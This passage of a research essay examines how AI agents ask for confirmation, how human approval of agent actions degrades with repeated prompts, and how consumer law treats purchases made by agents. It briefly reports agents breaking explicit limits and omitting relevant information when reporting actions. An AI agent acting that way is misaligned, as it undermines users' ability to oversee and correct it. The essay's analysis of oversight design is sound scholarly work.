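The last column divides call length by success rate, which gives the average time a caller would need if she kept ringing back until she succeeded, with the same chance each time. By this measure, the explicit version took newcomers almost no extra time, because the shorter calls with implicit confirmation failed so often. Staff did better with implicit confirmation, at least if a failed call only wasted time. The recogniser got 52% of newcomers' words right and 60% of the staff's, so part of the difference may be that staff had fewer mistakes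 to catch. The versions also differed in more than confirmation. The explicit one answered extra questions about train services, which lengthened its calls, and the implicit one gave up after repeated failures.

In *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling*, Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg (2004) found that users preferred a single confirmation at the end when nothing had gone wrong, and explicit confirmation when there was an error. A system can't simply follow these preferences, because it doesn't know in advance which values are wrong.

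Krahmer and colleagues suggested starting with implicit confirmation and switching to direct questions when the caller's replies show signs of trouble, such as corrections or repeated information. In 97% of cases, a program using features that the researchers had labelled by hand could correctly detect whether the system's last question contained a mistake. But they treated a mistake as correct if the caller had accepted it, so the method only finds mistakes that the caller has noticed.

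Direct questions may annoy people less now than they used to. In *Question Types for Knowledge Acquisition in LLM-based Dialogue Systems* (Komatani, Takeda and Nakano, 2026), a chat system asked people which country an unfamiliar dish came from. Users found direct questions no more annoying than implicit ones, whereas users of the researchers' earlier system, which used fixed templates, had found them more annoying. The new system always suggested the correct country, though, so users had no mistakes to catch. Answering a dozen or so questions about food is also much less tedious than approving an agent's actions all day.

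### When people see the same warning too often

Habituation is the decline in attention to a prompt as people see it repeatedly. Web browsers provide a lot of evidence about it because they stop people with a full-page warning when a site looks dangerous. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to more than 25 million of these warnings. The table shows how often they clicked through to the site anyway.

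| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may be a fake) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate (the browser can't verify the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People don't ignore every warning. Malware and phishing warnings were nearly always right, and most users turned back. Certificate warnings were often caused by harmless sites that had been set up badly, and Chrome users clicked through most of them. Half of those who clicked through did so in just over a second and a half.

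Chrome's certificate warnings also provide the best sign of habituation, because they came in several kinds.

| Problem with the certificate | Share of warnings | Clicked through | About half of the clicks came within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Wrong site name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

The more common the problem, the more often and the faster people dismissed the warning about it. Either habituation or experience would produce this pattern. Someone who visits the same badly configured office site every morning knows that it is safe and has no reason to read the warning again.

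Click-through rates differed between the browsers partly because Firefox, by default, remembered a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who avoids one site after a warning but visits another nine times. Her click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, although she made the same choices in both. Remembering a decision spares people needless prompts, which may leave them with more attention for the next one.

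A warning's appearance seems to matter less than one might expect. Firefox's certificate warning had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. Akhawe and Felt thought these probably contributed to its lower click-through rate than Chrome's but weren't the main reason, because the two browsers' malware warnings also looked different and the gap between them was much smaller. Requiring more clicks didn't help much either. Chrome's users dismissed its malware warning more often than Firefox's users did, even though it took two clicks instead of one. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks needed to get past a certificate warning, 84% made the third, apparently because they had already made up their minds.

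The content of the first screen may have more effect. Chrome's first screen named the problem with the certificate, and click-through rates varied by 24 percentage points depending on the problem. Firefox listed the problems only in a later dialog, and 80% to 88% of people who reached it went ahead for nearly every type of problem. These people had already chosen to continue, so the comparison is rough. But few users look for information that a warning leaves out. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings.

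Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that people's browsing history also affects whether they heed Chrome's malware warnings. An agent's user may similarly trust a command because she has approved ones like it before. That is sensible unless the new command differs in a detail she doesn't read.

### Permission prompts from coding agents

Browser warnings are unusual, but a coding agent may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93% and said users had "approval fatigue".

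An approval rate by itself can't show fatigue. If 97% of an agent's commands are fine, a user who reads every one carefully will approve 97% of them. To find out whether people are reading, someone has to show them a command they should refuse.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used the agent in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when they had already seen 50 or more prompts.

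The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, unless the researchers chose at random when each tester would see the command. Even early in a session, five out of six testers approved the command, so becoming tired of prompts during the session can't explain most of the failures, although professional testers may well have arrived with the habit of approving prompts.

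The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. Earlier laboratory studies of browser warnings, which Akhawe and Felt review, suggest that this matters a good deal. In one, 53% of participants ignored a warning on a bank's website, compared with only 36% of those using their own passwords. In another, more than 40% said that being in a laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. Developers working on their own projects would probably refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but this study doesn't show how many more.

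These testers still caught far fewer mistakes than the callers who corrected 90% of wrong values after a direct question. Stakes can't explain the difference, since the callers were volunteers following scenarios. The callers heard only about three direct questions per call, and nearly one in five concerned a mistake, so they had good reason to listen, whereas a tester might have approved dozens of harmless commands before the dangerous one. The callers' questions were also easier, because a caller knows whether she said 10 a.m., while a tester has to work out what a command will do. Barari and colleagues' survey respondents, who tended to accept a wrong category when a chatbot proposed it, may have had a similar problem, because the researchers had defined the categories.

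Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action at or above that level that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in which software reviewed the actions instead.

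The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't estimate how often ordinary sessions go wrong. The safety system may also flag the two kinds of session differently, and users who choose to keep manual prompts may do so because their work is riskier. Anthropic published the figures to justify making automated review the default, which gave it a reason to choose comparisons that favoured the change. These problems don't make the figures false, and the planted command is fairly strong evidence on its own, but the comparison of flagged sessions can't show that manual approval caused the extra harm.

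Many users deal with frequent prompts by switching them off. By June 2026, nearly half of the agent's command-line users had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking. Most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with no permission checks. So in some of the flagged sessions with manual approval, a standing rule may have let the harmful action through without the user seeing a prompt.

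### Approving a plan instead of each step

According to Anthropic, the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

That may be true, but a plan also gives people more to object to. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual steps, and her objections are independent of one another. If a plan has 16 steps, the chance that she objects to at least one is

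1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39.

She would then reject 39% of plans while giving each step as much attention as before. This is only an illustration, because real plans vary in length and a step in a plan isn't equivalent to a shell command. People may also reject a good plan because seeing it has given them a better idea, or because they want to add something.

The figure shows that users don't automatically approve whatever the agent proposes, but not how many bad plans they catch, because nobody planted mistakes in the plans. A user might reject a plan over the choice of a software library and overlook the line "remove the old data". Callers in the room-booking study corrected only 30% of wrong values that the system mentioned in passing, and a detail in the middle of a long plan is similarly easy to miss, although the reader can go back to it. A fair test would put one harmful step into plans of different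 lengths and count how many people object to it.

There are still good reasons to expect plans to work better than permission prompts. The user sees a plan right after making her request, while she still has it in mind, whereas permission prompts interrupt her after she has turned to something else. A plan can also explain why each action is necessary, and shows how the actions fit together. Deleting a folder may look reasonable until she sees that the next step needs a file from it. Asking once also tries her patience less than asking 50 times, which fits the preference for a single final confirmation that Sagawa and colleagues found when a conversation had gone well.

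But a plan can't cover what the agent discovers later. If the agent plans to cancel one reservation and finds two, the user's earlier approval doesn't settle which one to cancel. Agents also don't reliably follow instructions. In the developers' logs that Tang and colleagues studied, the most common complaint was that an agent had broken an explicit limit. So users who approve a plan still need protection against actions that depart from it. A prompt that appeared only for such departures would be rare, which would make users more likely to pay attention to it.

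### Confirming beforehand or undoing afterwards

The earlier calculation with Horvitz's rule assumed that a user catches every mistake when the agent asks her. Let *c* be the share she really catches, and keep the other assumptions, including costs of 100 for a mistake and 1 for a question. If the agent's chance of being wrong is 1 − *p*, a question prevents an average loss of 100*c*(1 − *p*). It is therefore worth asking only if

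1 − *p* > 1 / (100*c*).

| Share of mistakes the user catches | Ask if the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|
| 90%, as after direct questions about a room booking | 1.1% |
| 17%, as with the planted command early in a session | 5.9% |
| 5%, as with the planted command after 50 prompts | 20% |

An agent that is 90% sure should ask a user who is still attentive, but after 50 prompts, asking would do more harm than good. That doesn't justify going ahead, because a 10% chance of a serious mistake is just as dangerous when the user is tired. The prompt is no longer much of a safeguard, so the user needs a different one. Each unnecessary question may also lower *c* for later questions, an effect the formula leaves out.

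Undo is one alternative. It doesn't interrupt the user when the agent is right, but it works only if she notices the mistake in time. Suppose that undoing a mistake costs 5, and that she notices a share *u* of mistakes while she can still reverse them. A mistake then costs an average of

5*u* + 100(1 − *u*) = 100 − 95*u*.

With a prompt, a mistake causes an average loss of 100 − 100*c*, where *c* is the share of mistakes people catch when prompted, and each question adds 1 whether or not there is a mistake. If people catch only 13.6% of mistakes when prompted, undo protects them better if they notice at least about 15% afterwards. If they catch 90% when prompted, they would have to notice nearly 95% afterwards, or somewhat less when mistakes are rare, because the agent still asks before every action. The web accessibility criterion for legal and financial transactions accepts either reversal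 or review as a safeguard, but which one protects people better depends on how many mistakes they catch when prompted and how many they notice afterwards.

Both rates vary with the kind of mistake. Some mistakes are much easier to see once they have happened. In the study by Valadez and colleagues, a user could tell that something was wrong when the buildings disappeared from her map, but a prompt describing the same change in technical terms might have meant nothing to her. Other mistakes stay hidden after they happen. For example, a traveller may not try to open a deleted folder until the period for restoring it has passed.

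Coding agents already rely on undo to some extent. In the automated mode that Anthropic describes, the agent can edit files in the user's project without a prompt or any other check, because developers can review the edits through version control, software that records each change. This works because the record shows every changed line. An agent that reports only "done" gives its user much less information for spotting a mistake. When Zhao and colleagues made an action reversible, most of the agents that went ahead usually failed to mention that a second record had matched.

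Some actions can't be undone. A password posted on a public website can't be made secret again, and money sent to a stranger may not be refunded. Designers can't count on people to do such tasks themselves, since the students Dizon and colleagues studied showed no sign of delegating deletions less readily than other operations. Confirmation requests remain useful for these actions, and they are more likely to work if the agent hasn't already used up the user's attention with requests to confirm reversible edits. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

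Software can sometimes make an action reversible for a while. An email program can wait half a minute before it sends a message, and an agent can reserve a seat before paying for it. The Boston traveller could then look at the reservation when she had time, see "Thursday" beside the departure time and change it. If she doesn't look before the reservation expires, she loses the seat, so the agent has to decide whether to treat her silence as approval.

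## Is agreement given in conversation weaker consent?

An agent that pays for a reservation because the user hasn't replied is relying on consent she may never have given. Most accounts of valid consent share four conditions. The person has to know what she is agreeing to. She must agree voluntarily, through an act that other people can recognise as agreement. Her consent covers only certain things. And she must be able to withdraw it, at least for a while.

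The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, includes nearly all these conditions in its definition of consent, and it doesn't accept silence or pre-ticked boxes. Contract law is less demanding. Courts generally ask how a reasonable person would have understood what the buyer said and did, so a buyer can owe money under terms she never read. A contract can therefore bind someone whose consent was poor, which is one reason lawmakers have taken an interest in the screens where people buy things.

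### What "something suitable" covers

Suppose a user tells her agent, "I'm in Lisbon from the 12th to the 14th, book something suitable," and it buys a non-refundable room for €390. She agreed to a hotel in Lisbon on those nights, but she can't have agreed to that particular room, because she had never heard of it. At most she agreed to let the agent pick one, and the only other limit she set was that it be "suitable."

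With that limit, she may have authorised any room that actually suits her, or any room that the agent honestly judges to be suitable. The difference matters only when the agent misjudges a room, because she then consented to the purchase only under the second reading. The hotel can't tell which she meant, and she may not have thought about it.

When a user asks a chatbot for a hotel, it may not be clear that she has placed an order. Someone who types the same words into a search engine expects a list of hotels. In its *Position Paper DFA* (2025), the Portuguese consumer organisation DECO complains that people using chatbots and virtual assistants are too often unaware that they have made a contract. The paper gives no figures, but the problem is easy to imagine, since an order and an enquiry can look the same in a chat window. On a booking site, the user moves from a list of rooms to a payment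 page, so she is unlikely to confuse browsing with ordering.

### The button and the typing error

Article 8(2) of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, in the amended text that Better Regulation reproduces, sets rules for that payment page when an online order obliges a consumer to pay. Directly before she orders, the trader must show her certain information, including what she is buying and the total price. The trader must also make sure she explicitly acknowledges that she will have to pay. If she orders with a button "or a similar function", its label must say "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous. Lewis Silkin's *CJEU considers what an online order button should tell consumers* (2024) notes that most traders prefer something shorter, such as "pay now". If the trader gets the label wrong, the order doesn't bind the consumer.

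The EU's Court of Justice has applied this strictly. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a guest reserved hotel rooms on Booking.com by clicking a button labelled "complete booking" in German. He didn't turn up, and the hotel charged him €2,240. The court held that only the words on the button count, however clear the rest of the page is. It left a German court to decide whether German speakers would take "booking" to involve a promise to pay.

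A later case concerned a tenant who used a website to reclaim excess rent. CDE Almería's *CJEU judgment the order button or a similar function must clearly indicate* explains that he would owe the company a third of the annual rent saved only if its claim succeeded. Although he had ticked a box accepting those terms, the court ruled in 2024 that the order button still had to warn him about payment. A standing instruction to an agent, such as "buy it if the price drops below €200", has a similar structure, because the user gives it now and pays later if a condition is met. The ruling doesn't settle how such instructions should be treated, since the user gives them to her own agent rather than to a seller.

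A chat can satisfy the directive's main requirement, because the duty to obtain an explicit acknowledgement from the customer doesn't depend on there being a button. A hotel's chatbot could describe the room, state the price and ask whether she wants to order it and pay. The rule is much harder to apply when the customer's own agent visits the hotel's website and presses a correctly labelled button, because the hotel has done everything the law requires but she hasn't seen the label.

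The directive's rule on extras has the same weakness. If a trader adds a paid extra through a default that the buyer has to reject, such as a pre-ticked box for breakfast, the buyer can claim the money back. If the box starts empty and the buyer's agent ticks it, the default comes from the agent rather than the trader, and the rule wasn't written for that case.

A separate EU law, the E-Commerce Directive, deals with mistakes. Article 11 requires sellers to acknowledge online orders without undue delay (Arroyo Amayuelas, 2025, *EU Digital Law. Art 11 E-Commerce D. Placing of the order*). Sellers must also give buyers a way to find and correct input errors before ordering. Contracts made entirely by email or "equivalent individual communications" are exempt. A typed exchange with a hotel receptionist probably falls within that exemption. A chatbot that handles every guest by the same procedure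 seems closer to a web shop, but the wording doesn't make this explicit.

Even where the article applies, it may not help the user in Lisbon. She made no input error, because she meant to type "something suitable". The agent chose the non-refundable rate afterwards, when it filled in what she hadn't specified.

The American rule on mistakes in automated transactions appears in section 10 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act uses "electronic agent" for any program that acts without a person reviewing each step, so an ordinary web shop has one. Under Arizona's version, set out in the Arizona State Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, an individual may avoid the effect of an error she made in dealing with another person's electronic agent if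 the agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it.

PocketLaw's *Rules Applicable When Change or Error in Electronic Record Occurs*, which covers Georgia's version, lists three further requirements: once she finds out, she must promptly tell the other side that she didn't intend the order, she must take reasonable steps to return what she received, and she must not have benefited from it. Customers are much less likely to be able to cancel under this rule if a shop shows them a summary before they order than if a chatbot books as soon as it reads their message.

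How well the rule fits depends on who made the mistake. The rule describes a guest who types "12 nights" to a hotel's chatbot when she means two, and the chatbot books at once. If she types "2" and the chatbot records 12, the error isn't hers, so she would have to rely on general contract law. If her own agent enters 12 on the hotel's website, she made no error and never dealt with the hotel's software. She could argue that the agent's acts count as hers, but the website gave the agent a chance to correct the number and the agent didn't use it.

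Buyers can sometimes withdraw instead. EU law allows 14 days for many online purchases, and since 19 June 2026 online stores have had to provide a clear withdrawal function where the customer made the contract, according to ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*. This right helps when an agent orders the wrong kettle, but it doesn't cover a hotel room for fixed dates or the Boston flight. People who delegate travel bookings therefore depend more on what happens before the purchase.

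### Binding the user to her agent's choices

The European Law Institute is an independent body that drafts proposals for lawmakers. Its *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023) starts from the position that whatever a "digital assistant" does counts legally as the act of the consumer who deployed it. This protects hotels and shops, which can't be expected to check what instructions a customer gave her software. In return, the consumer should be able to set and review the criteria the assistant uses, switch it off, and approve or stop a contract before it binds her.

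The Institute preferred letting users stop a purchase to making them approve each one, because constant approvals would defeat the purpose of automation. It suggests sending the user a phone notification and then giving her a short time to object. If she does nothing, the contract goes ahead and binds her.

This arrangement is sensible for someone who sees the notification. But if she is asleep or on a plane, she neither knows about the purchase nor does anything to agree to it, and her consent rests entirely on her earlier decision to use the assistant. The length of the period matters a great deal, and the Institute says only that it should be brief.

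The Institute's proposal is more protective about what users are assumed to know. An assistant may read a "no refunds" notice without telling its user. The Institute proposes that when a trader must provide information, the user should receive it at the same time as her assistant. Anything else the assistant finds should count as known to her only if she can access it, for example in a log. She may never read the log, but the proposal would at least prevent a trader from relying on facts that were only ever available to the assistant.

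One of the Institute's suggested amendments seems less well judged. It would have Article 11 of the E-Commerce Directive require a way for consumers "or a digital assistant deployed by them" to correct input errors. An assistant that misread "the 12th" would then be checking its own reading. It might catch a number it had entered wrongly, but it would have no reason to flag a date that matched its misreading.

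In 2023 the European Law Institute assumed that even an assistant's unexpected actions would bind the consumer to the seller, leaving her to claim against the company that supplied the assistant. It softened this position in the full set of model rules it adopted in April 2025. *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the main provisions. Article 22 limits how far the assistant's actions bind the consumer when it departs from what she could reasonably expect. Article 6 requires suppliers to build in confirmation or a chance to object, or to let consumers opt out entirely.

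At the same event, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, worried that the change might be unfair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably, and thought some of the duties on suppliers might be too heavy. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, warned that parts of the rules might go too far and hold back innovation. The rules are only a proposal, and the European Law Institute is now drafting *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, a project that runs until March 2027.

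Regulators have so far said more about businesses' agents than about consumers' own. The British Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells companies that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. A hotel, for example, is responsible if its chatbot misleads a guest. On consumers' own agents, *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from a group of British regulators called the DRCF, says that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, which makes it hard for the user to follow what is happening. According to Bristows' *Spotlight on Agentic AI*, the Mills Review by Britain's financial regulator warned that consumers may also struggle to undo decisions that an agent took without human checkpoints.

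The EU may change its rules, but it is unclear what this would do for users of agents. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would prohibit all traders from running online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whereas an existing ban covers only online platforms. The proposal would probably cover a hotel chatbot that tricked guests into taking a more expensive room. It is less clear whether it would cover a page designed to mislead the guest's agent, which the Institute had wanted to ban explicitly. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well where AI agents are involved.

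### What a signed mandate records

Payment companies can't wait for these questions to be settled, because they need to know whether to release the money. In Britain, rules requiring "active consent" at the point of sale are a large part of the reason that fully autonomous buying isn't readily available, according to Which?'s *I'm a consumer rights expert*. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, an open standard that records what a user has authorised in signed digital documents called mandates. In the original version, a purchase with the user present works roughly like this:

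1. The user asks for a room in Lisbon, and her agent records the request in an intent mandate.
2. The agent finds a room. The hotel draws up a cart listing the room, the price and the terms, and signs it, which commits the hotel to that offer.
3. The agent shows the user the cart. If she approves, her device adds her signature, and the result is a cart mandate.
4. A payment mandate goes to the card network and the bank. It tells them that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

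If the user won't be present for the purchase, she signs the intent mandate in advance. It can set a price limit, name acceptable sellers, require a refundable booking and give an expiry date. It also contains the agent's restatement of what she wants. The agent can then buy anything that fits the mandate without asking her again, although a seller unsure whether its offer matches can require her to return and confirm.

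To sign a document digitally, the user's device uses a secret key to compute a code from the document's exact contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check that code, and the check fails if someone has altered a single character. A valid signature is therefore strong evidence that the user's device approved the document and that nobody has changed it since. If the user signs a mandate with a €400 limit and her agent later pays €500, the bank can see that the payment exceeded her authority. A chat transcript held by the agent's supplier would be weaker evidence, because the supplier could edit it.

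The signature can't show that she read the document or that the agent restated her request correctly. If she asked for somewhere quiet and the agent wrote "central", she may sign without noticing, and the record will then support the agent's version. Someone who has her phone and passcode may also be able to sign as her.

A signed cart specifies one room at one price, while an intent mandate can leave much more open. Suppose a user signs an intent mandate for a refundable room under €400, and 64 rooms in Lisbon qualify. Software can check the price and refund terms, but the agent still chooses among the 64 rooms, which amounts to six bits (log₂ 64) that the user left undecided. If the user also wrote "suitable", no signature can establish whether a room by the motorway counts.

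The mandate would be most useful in a dispute about money or dates, which are the easiest limits to state, and least useful in one about the preferences that led her to use ordinary language.

### Saying yes and clicking "accept"

Amazon's Alexa lets people consent to sharing personal data with outside apps, called skills, by saying yes partway through a conversation, where they once had to open a phone app. In *Can You Meaningfully Consent in Eight Seconds?*, named for roughly how long Alexa waits for an answer, Seymour, Cote and Such (2022) accept that speaking is more convenient but argue that a request in the middle of a task leaves little time to think. They also argue that because everything comes through one loudspeaker, people may not know whether they are answering Amazon or another company.

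Consent given in conversation may be less informed or less freely given. A person who doesn't know who is asking doesn't know what she is agreeing to, and one who feels hurried may say yes to get on with her task. On a screen, she can at least leave the page open while she decides.

The same researchers followed this in 2023 with *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, in which experts from universities, companies and the public sector rated possible requirements for verbal consent and discussed their reasons over several rounds. The recommendations included asking users for fewer decisions and treating permissions differently depending on whether the user can refuse them. The study gathered informed opinion on what good verbal consent needs, but it didn't measure how well people understand what they have agreed to aloud, or whether they understand it better on a screen.

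Consent given on a screen is often weak too. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog, which differed in their wording and buttons. People were less likely to consent when the request was polite and the buttons made it clear that they had a choice. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily they accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of licence agreements had trained people to accept without thinking.

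These users had taken extra steps to protect their privacy, so indifference is an unlikely explanation. The result weakens the case for treating a click on a labelled button as proof of consent. All 12 versions of the dialog produced clicks, which are easy to identify, but how many people clicked depended partly on whether the dialog looked like something they were used to dismissing. The low refusal rate for the dangerous commands planted among coding agents' permission prompts suggests that this habit persists.

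Some evidence favours conversation. *Inform the Uninformed* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared an AI chatbot with an ordinary form for explaining an online study to potential participants. Participants in online research normally get a long document and have nobody to ask. With the chatbot, they read the consent material better and felt more in control, and the power gap between them and the researchers seemed smaller.

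A chatbot can answer a question such as "What happens if I change my mind?" before going on to the next point, whereas someone reading a form may carry on without finding the answer. This is an advantage for the first condition of consent, which forms often fail to meet.

But this chatbot's job was to explain, whereas a hotel earns money when the guest says yes, and its chatbot can use the same fluency to steer her past the cancellation terms. The participants were also deciding about one study, with the whole document available. Someone who sends an agent to find a room is told only what the agent reports. A "yes" in a chat can also be as automatic as a click, as it seems to have been for some of Barari and colleagues' survey respondents.

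Neither body of evidence shows that consent given in conversation is generally weaker than consent given on a form. People got into the habit of accepting licence agreements without reading text that was available to them, whereas the worry about Alexa is that it gives people too little time and information. These problems need different remedies. A better test for shopping agents would randomly assign buyers to a chat or a form and ask them soon afterwards what they had bought, what it cost and whether they could cancel. It should also include cases where the agent proposes something slightly wrong, because a buyer can describe her purchase perfectly and still not have wanted it.

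### Can someone agree to whatever the agent chooses?

People who defend broad delegation can point out that it is an ordinary choice. A diner who orders the chef's menu agrees to dishes she can't name, and nobody thinks she has been tricked. A busy person may care more about not having to think about hotels than about which hotel she gets. Requiring her to review every room would override her decision about how to spend her time, which consent is also supposed to respect.

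The European Law Institute took this view in 2023. It said the consumer makes her informed decision when she consciously chooses to act through the assistant, which then works from criteria she has chosen. A United Nations convention on electronic contracts, which the Institute quotes, similarly provides that a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed each action of an automated system. Such a contract can still be invalid for other reasons.

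The opposing view is that people can't consent to what they had no way of foreseeing. The diner knows the price of the menu and that she will get dinner. If the chef adds a €200 bottle of wine, her order doesn't cover it, even if it suits the meal. Similarly, the user in Lisbon can foresee that her agent might book a hotel she hasn't heard of, but she may have no idea that it could sign her up for a paid membership to get a cheaper rate. Even if the membership saves her money this time, it is a different kind of commitment from the one she asked for.

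She may also be unable to foresee how the agent chooses. The Institute's examples are an assistant that considers only its top three options and one that sends customers to whichever traders pay the highest commission. When she asks for "something suitable", she seems to be asking the agent to judge on her behalf. If she doesn't know that hotels are paying for her custom, she doesn't know what she has delegated, even if the room is pleasant. The Institute would require suppliers to disclose such limits and conflicts. The habit that Böhme and Köpsell found would undermine disclosure in a long set of terms.

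The two positions are more similar than they appear, because both depend on how one describes what the user had to foresee. Requiring her to foresee the actual room would make delegation impossible, while requiring her to foresee only that the agent will "do something about the trip" would allow almost anything, including the membership. A reasonable standard is that she must foresee the kind of commitment and the most it could cost her. By that standard, "something suitable" covers the choice between two similar hotels at a normal price. It gives weak authority for a non-refundable room while her dates are uncertain, and none for the membership.

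Someone still has to bear the loss. Suppose the agent books a €390 room that she could not have expected, and the hotel can't resell it. Under the Institute's 2023 approach, she pays the hotel and tries to recover the money from the agent's supplier, which the Institute admits may be difficult in practice. If Article 22 releases her, the hotel loses the sale although it did nothing wrong and could not read her instructions, which was Tang's objection. The supplier is better placed than either of them to make the agent ask first, but the hotel has no contract with the supplier, and she may have accepted the supplier's terms with a single click.

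## Can conversation be combined with structured controls without losing precision?

An agent that asks before buying could show the traveller a booking form, already filled in from her sentence, and let her correct it instead of asking for confirmation in chat. This is a mixed design, which combines free language with visible, editable controls. Colazzo (2026), in *Beyond the Conversational Paradigm*, places chat and graphical interfaces on a continuum and suggests that the best point on it depends on the user and the task. Her paper outlines a research project and has no results yet, but in the 3D-scene study, most participants combined prompts with controls when they could choose how to work.

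Mixed designs differ in which functions of a form they restore.

| Design | What it restores | What the system still has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Language fills in fields, which the user edits | The list of decisions, and one place to check them | Turning the sentence into values |
| The system replies with choices or a form | Prompts for forgotten details, and limits on the answers | Deciding what to ask |
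| The user points at an object and describes the change | A target that certainly exists | Interpreting the description |
| The agent shows a plan before acting | A review before submission | Carrying out the plan as written |

### Filling in a form from a sentence

*Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* tested the first design with people who design app screens. The form's fields range from the product's purpose and intended users down to single buttons. A designer can fill them in herself or write a description, which GPT-5 sorts into the fields. She can leave any field blank. Another model then generates the screen. If she asks for an analysis, the system adds the choices the model made on its own, highlighted in blue. For a "playful and engaging" style, these might include gradient backgrounds and rounded corners.

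Fourteen practitioners used both this system and a chat interface with the same generating model, then rated them out of 7.

| | Chat | Editable fields |
|---|---|---|
| Helped them think the task through | 3.93 | 6.14 |
| Let them express what they wanted | 4.64 | 5.93 |
| Made the output understandable | 3.86 | 5.93 |
| Made changes easy | 3.71 | 6.00 |
| Produced a result that matched their goal | 4.86 | 5.64 |

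The gap was smallest on the last question, which comes closest to measuring precision. The researchers didn't compare the finished screens with what people had wanted, so the study mainly shows that people felt more in control. Still, eleven participants liked that the system pointed out empty fields, and one said this showed what was missing from the prompt. That supports Shneiderman's old argument that a fixed set of terms helps people work out what to ask for.

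Five participants complained that chat changed things they hadn't mentioned. One had asked for a change at the top of a screen and found that the button colours at the bottom had also changed. The fields reduce this problem because the system can show the model exactly which value has changed. But the model still regenerates the whole component, so it can alter other parts.

The blue highlights appear only after the model has generated the screen. That works for a design, which the user can generate again, but it would be too late for booking a plane ticket. GPT-5 produces the highlights by examining the finished code and a screenshot, so they are one model's interpretation of another model's work, not a record of why the other model made each choice.

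### Forms made to order

*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that answers a question with a small web application instead of text. Someone who asks how to learn the piano might get a practice tool that responds as she plays. A language model lists what the application needs, then maps out its screens and how each part responds to clicks. It then writes the code, scores the result and improves it over up to five rounds.

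On 100 queries written by an AI model, evaluators preferred the application to a text reply from the same model 84% of the time, and to a reply from GPT-4o 69% of the time. On 380 queries that 76 people brought themselves, the application was preferred in 50.8% of comparisons and text in 41.1%. These figures measure preference, not accuracy. Among comments that mentioned credibility or professionalism, 86.5% favoured the application, although many users thought both answers were reasonable. Chen and colleagues warn that polished presentation may make people overconfident in incorrect content.

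A generated booking form would carry the same risk. Its neat fields suggest that somebody has worked out what a booking requires, but a model generated them a moment ago. A model that overlooks baggage won't ask about it in chat or create a form field for it.

Another option is to keep the existing page and use language only to get help with it, since precise controls are of little use to someone who can't find or understand them. Hao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Chat and Clicks*, first watched nine newcomers use two complicated web tools, one for exploring data and one for building neural networks. In 40 of the 159 difficulties they recorded, people didn't know what something on the screen was, and in 31 they couldn't find what they needed.

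Their browser extension, DOMSteer, lets users describe a difficulty in their own words. It then changes the page, for example by adding an explanation, highlighting a button or regrouping a long list, and the user continues with the page's own controls. Twelve people each did four tasks with DOMSteer on one of the tools and four with a chat assistant, ChatGPT Atlas, on the other. The researchers also had Atlas's autonomous agent attempt all eight tasks six times.

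| | Accuracy | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| DOMSteer | 100% | 181.7 seconds |
| Chat assistant | 91.7% | 241.5 seconds |
| Autonomous agent | 79.2% | Shorter than both |

People were significantly faster with DOMSteer than with chat, but the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. That difference was four answers out of 48, if each answer was marked simply right or wrong. The agent was significantly less accurate than people using DOMSteer, though newer agents would probably do better.

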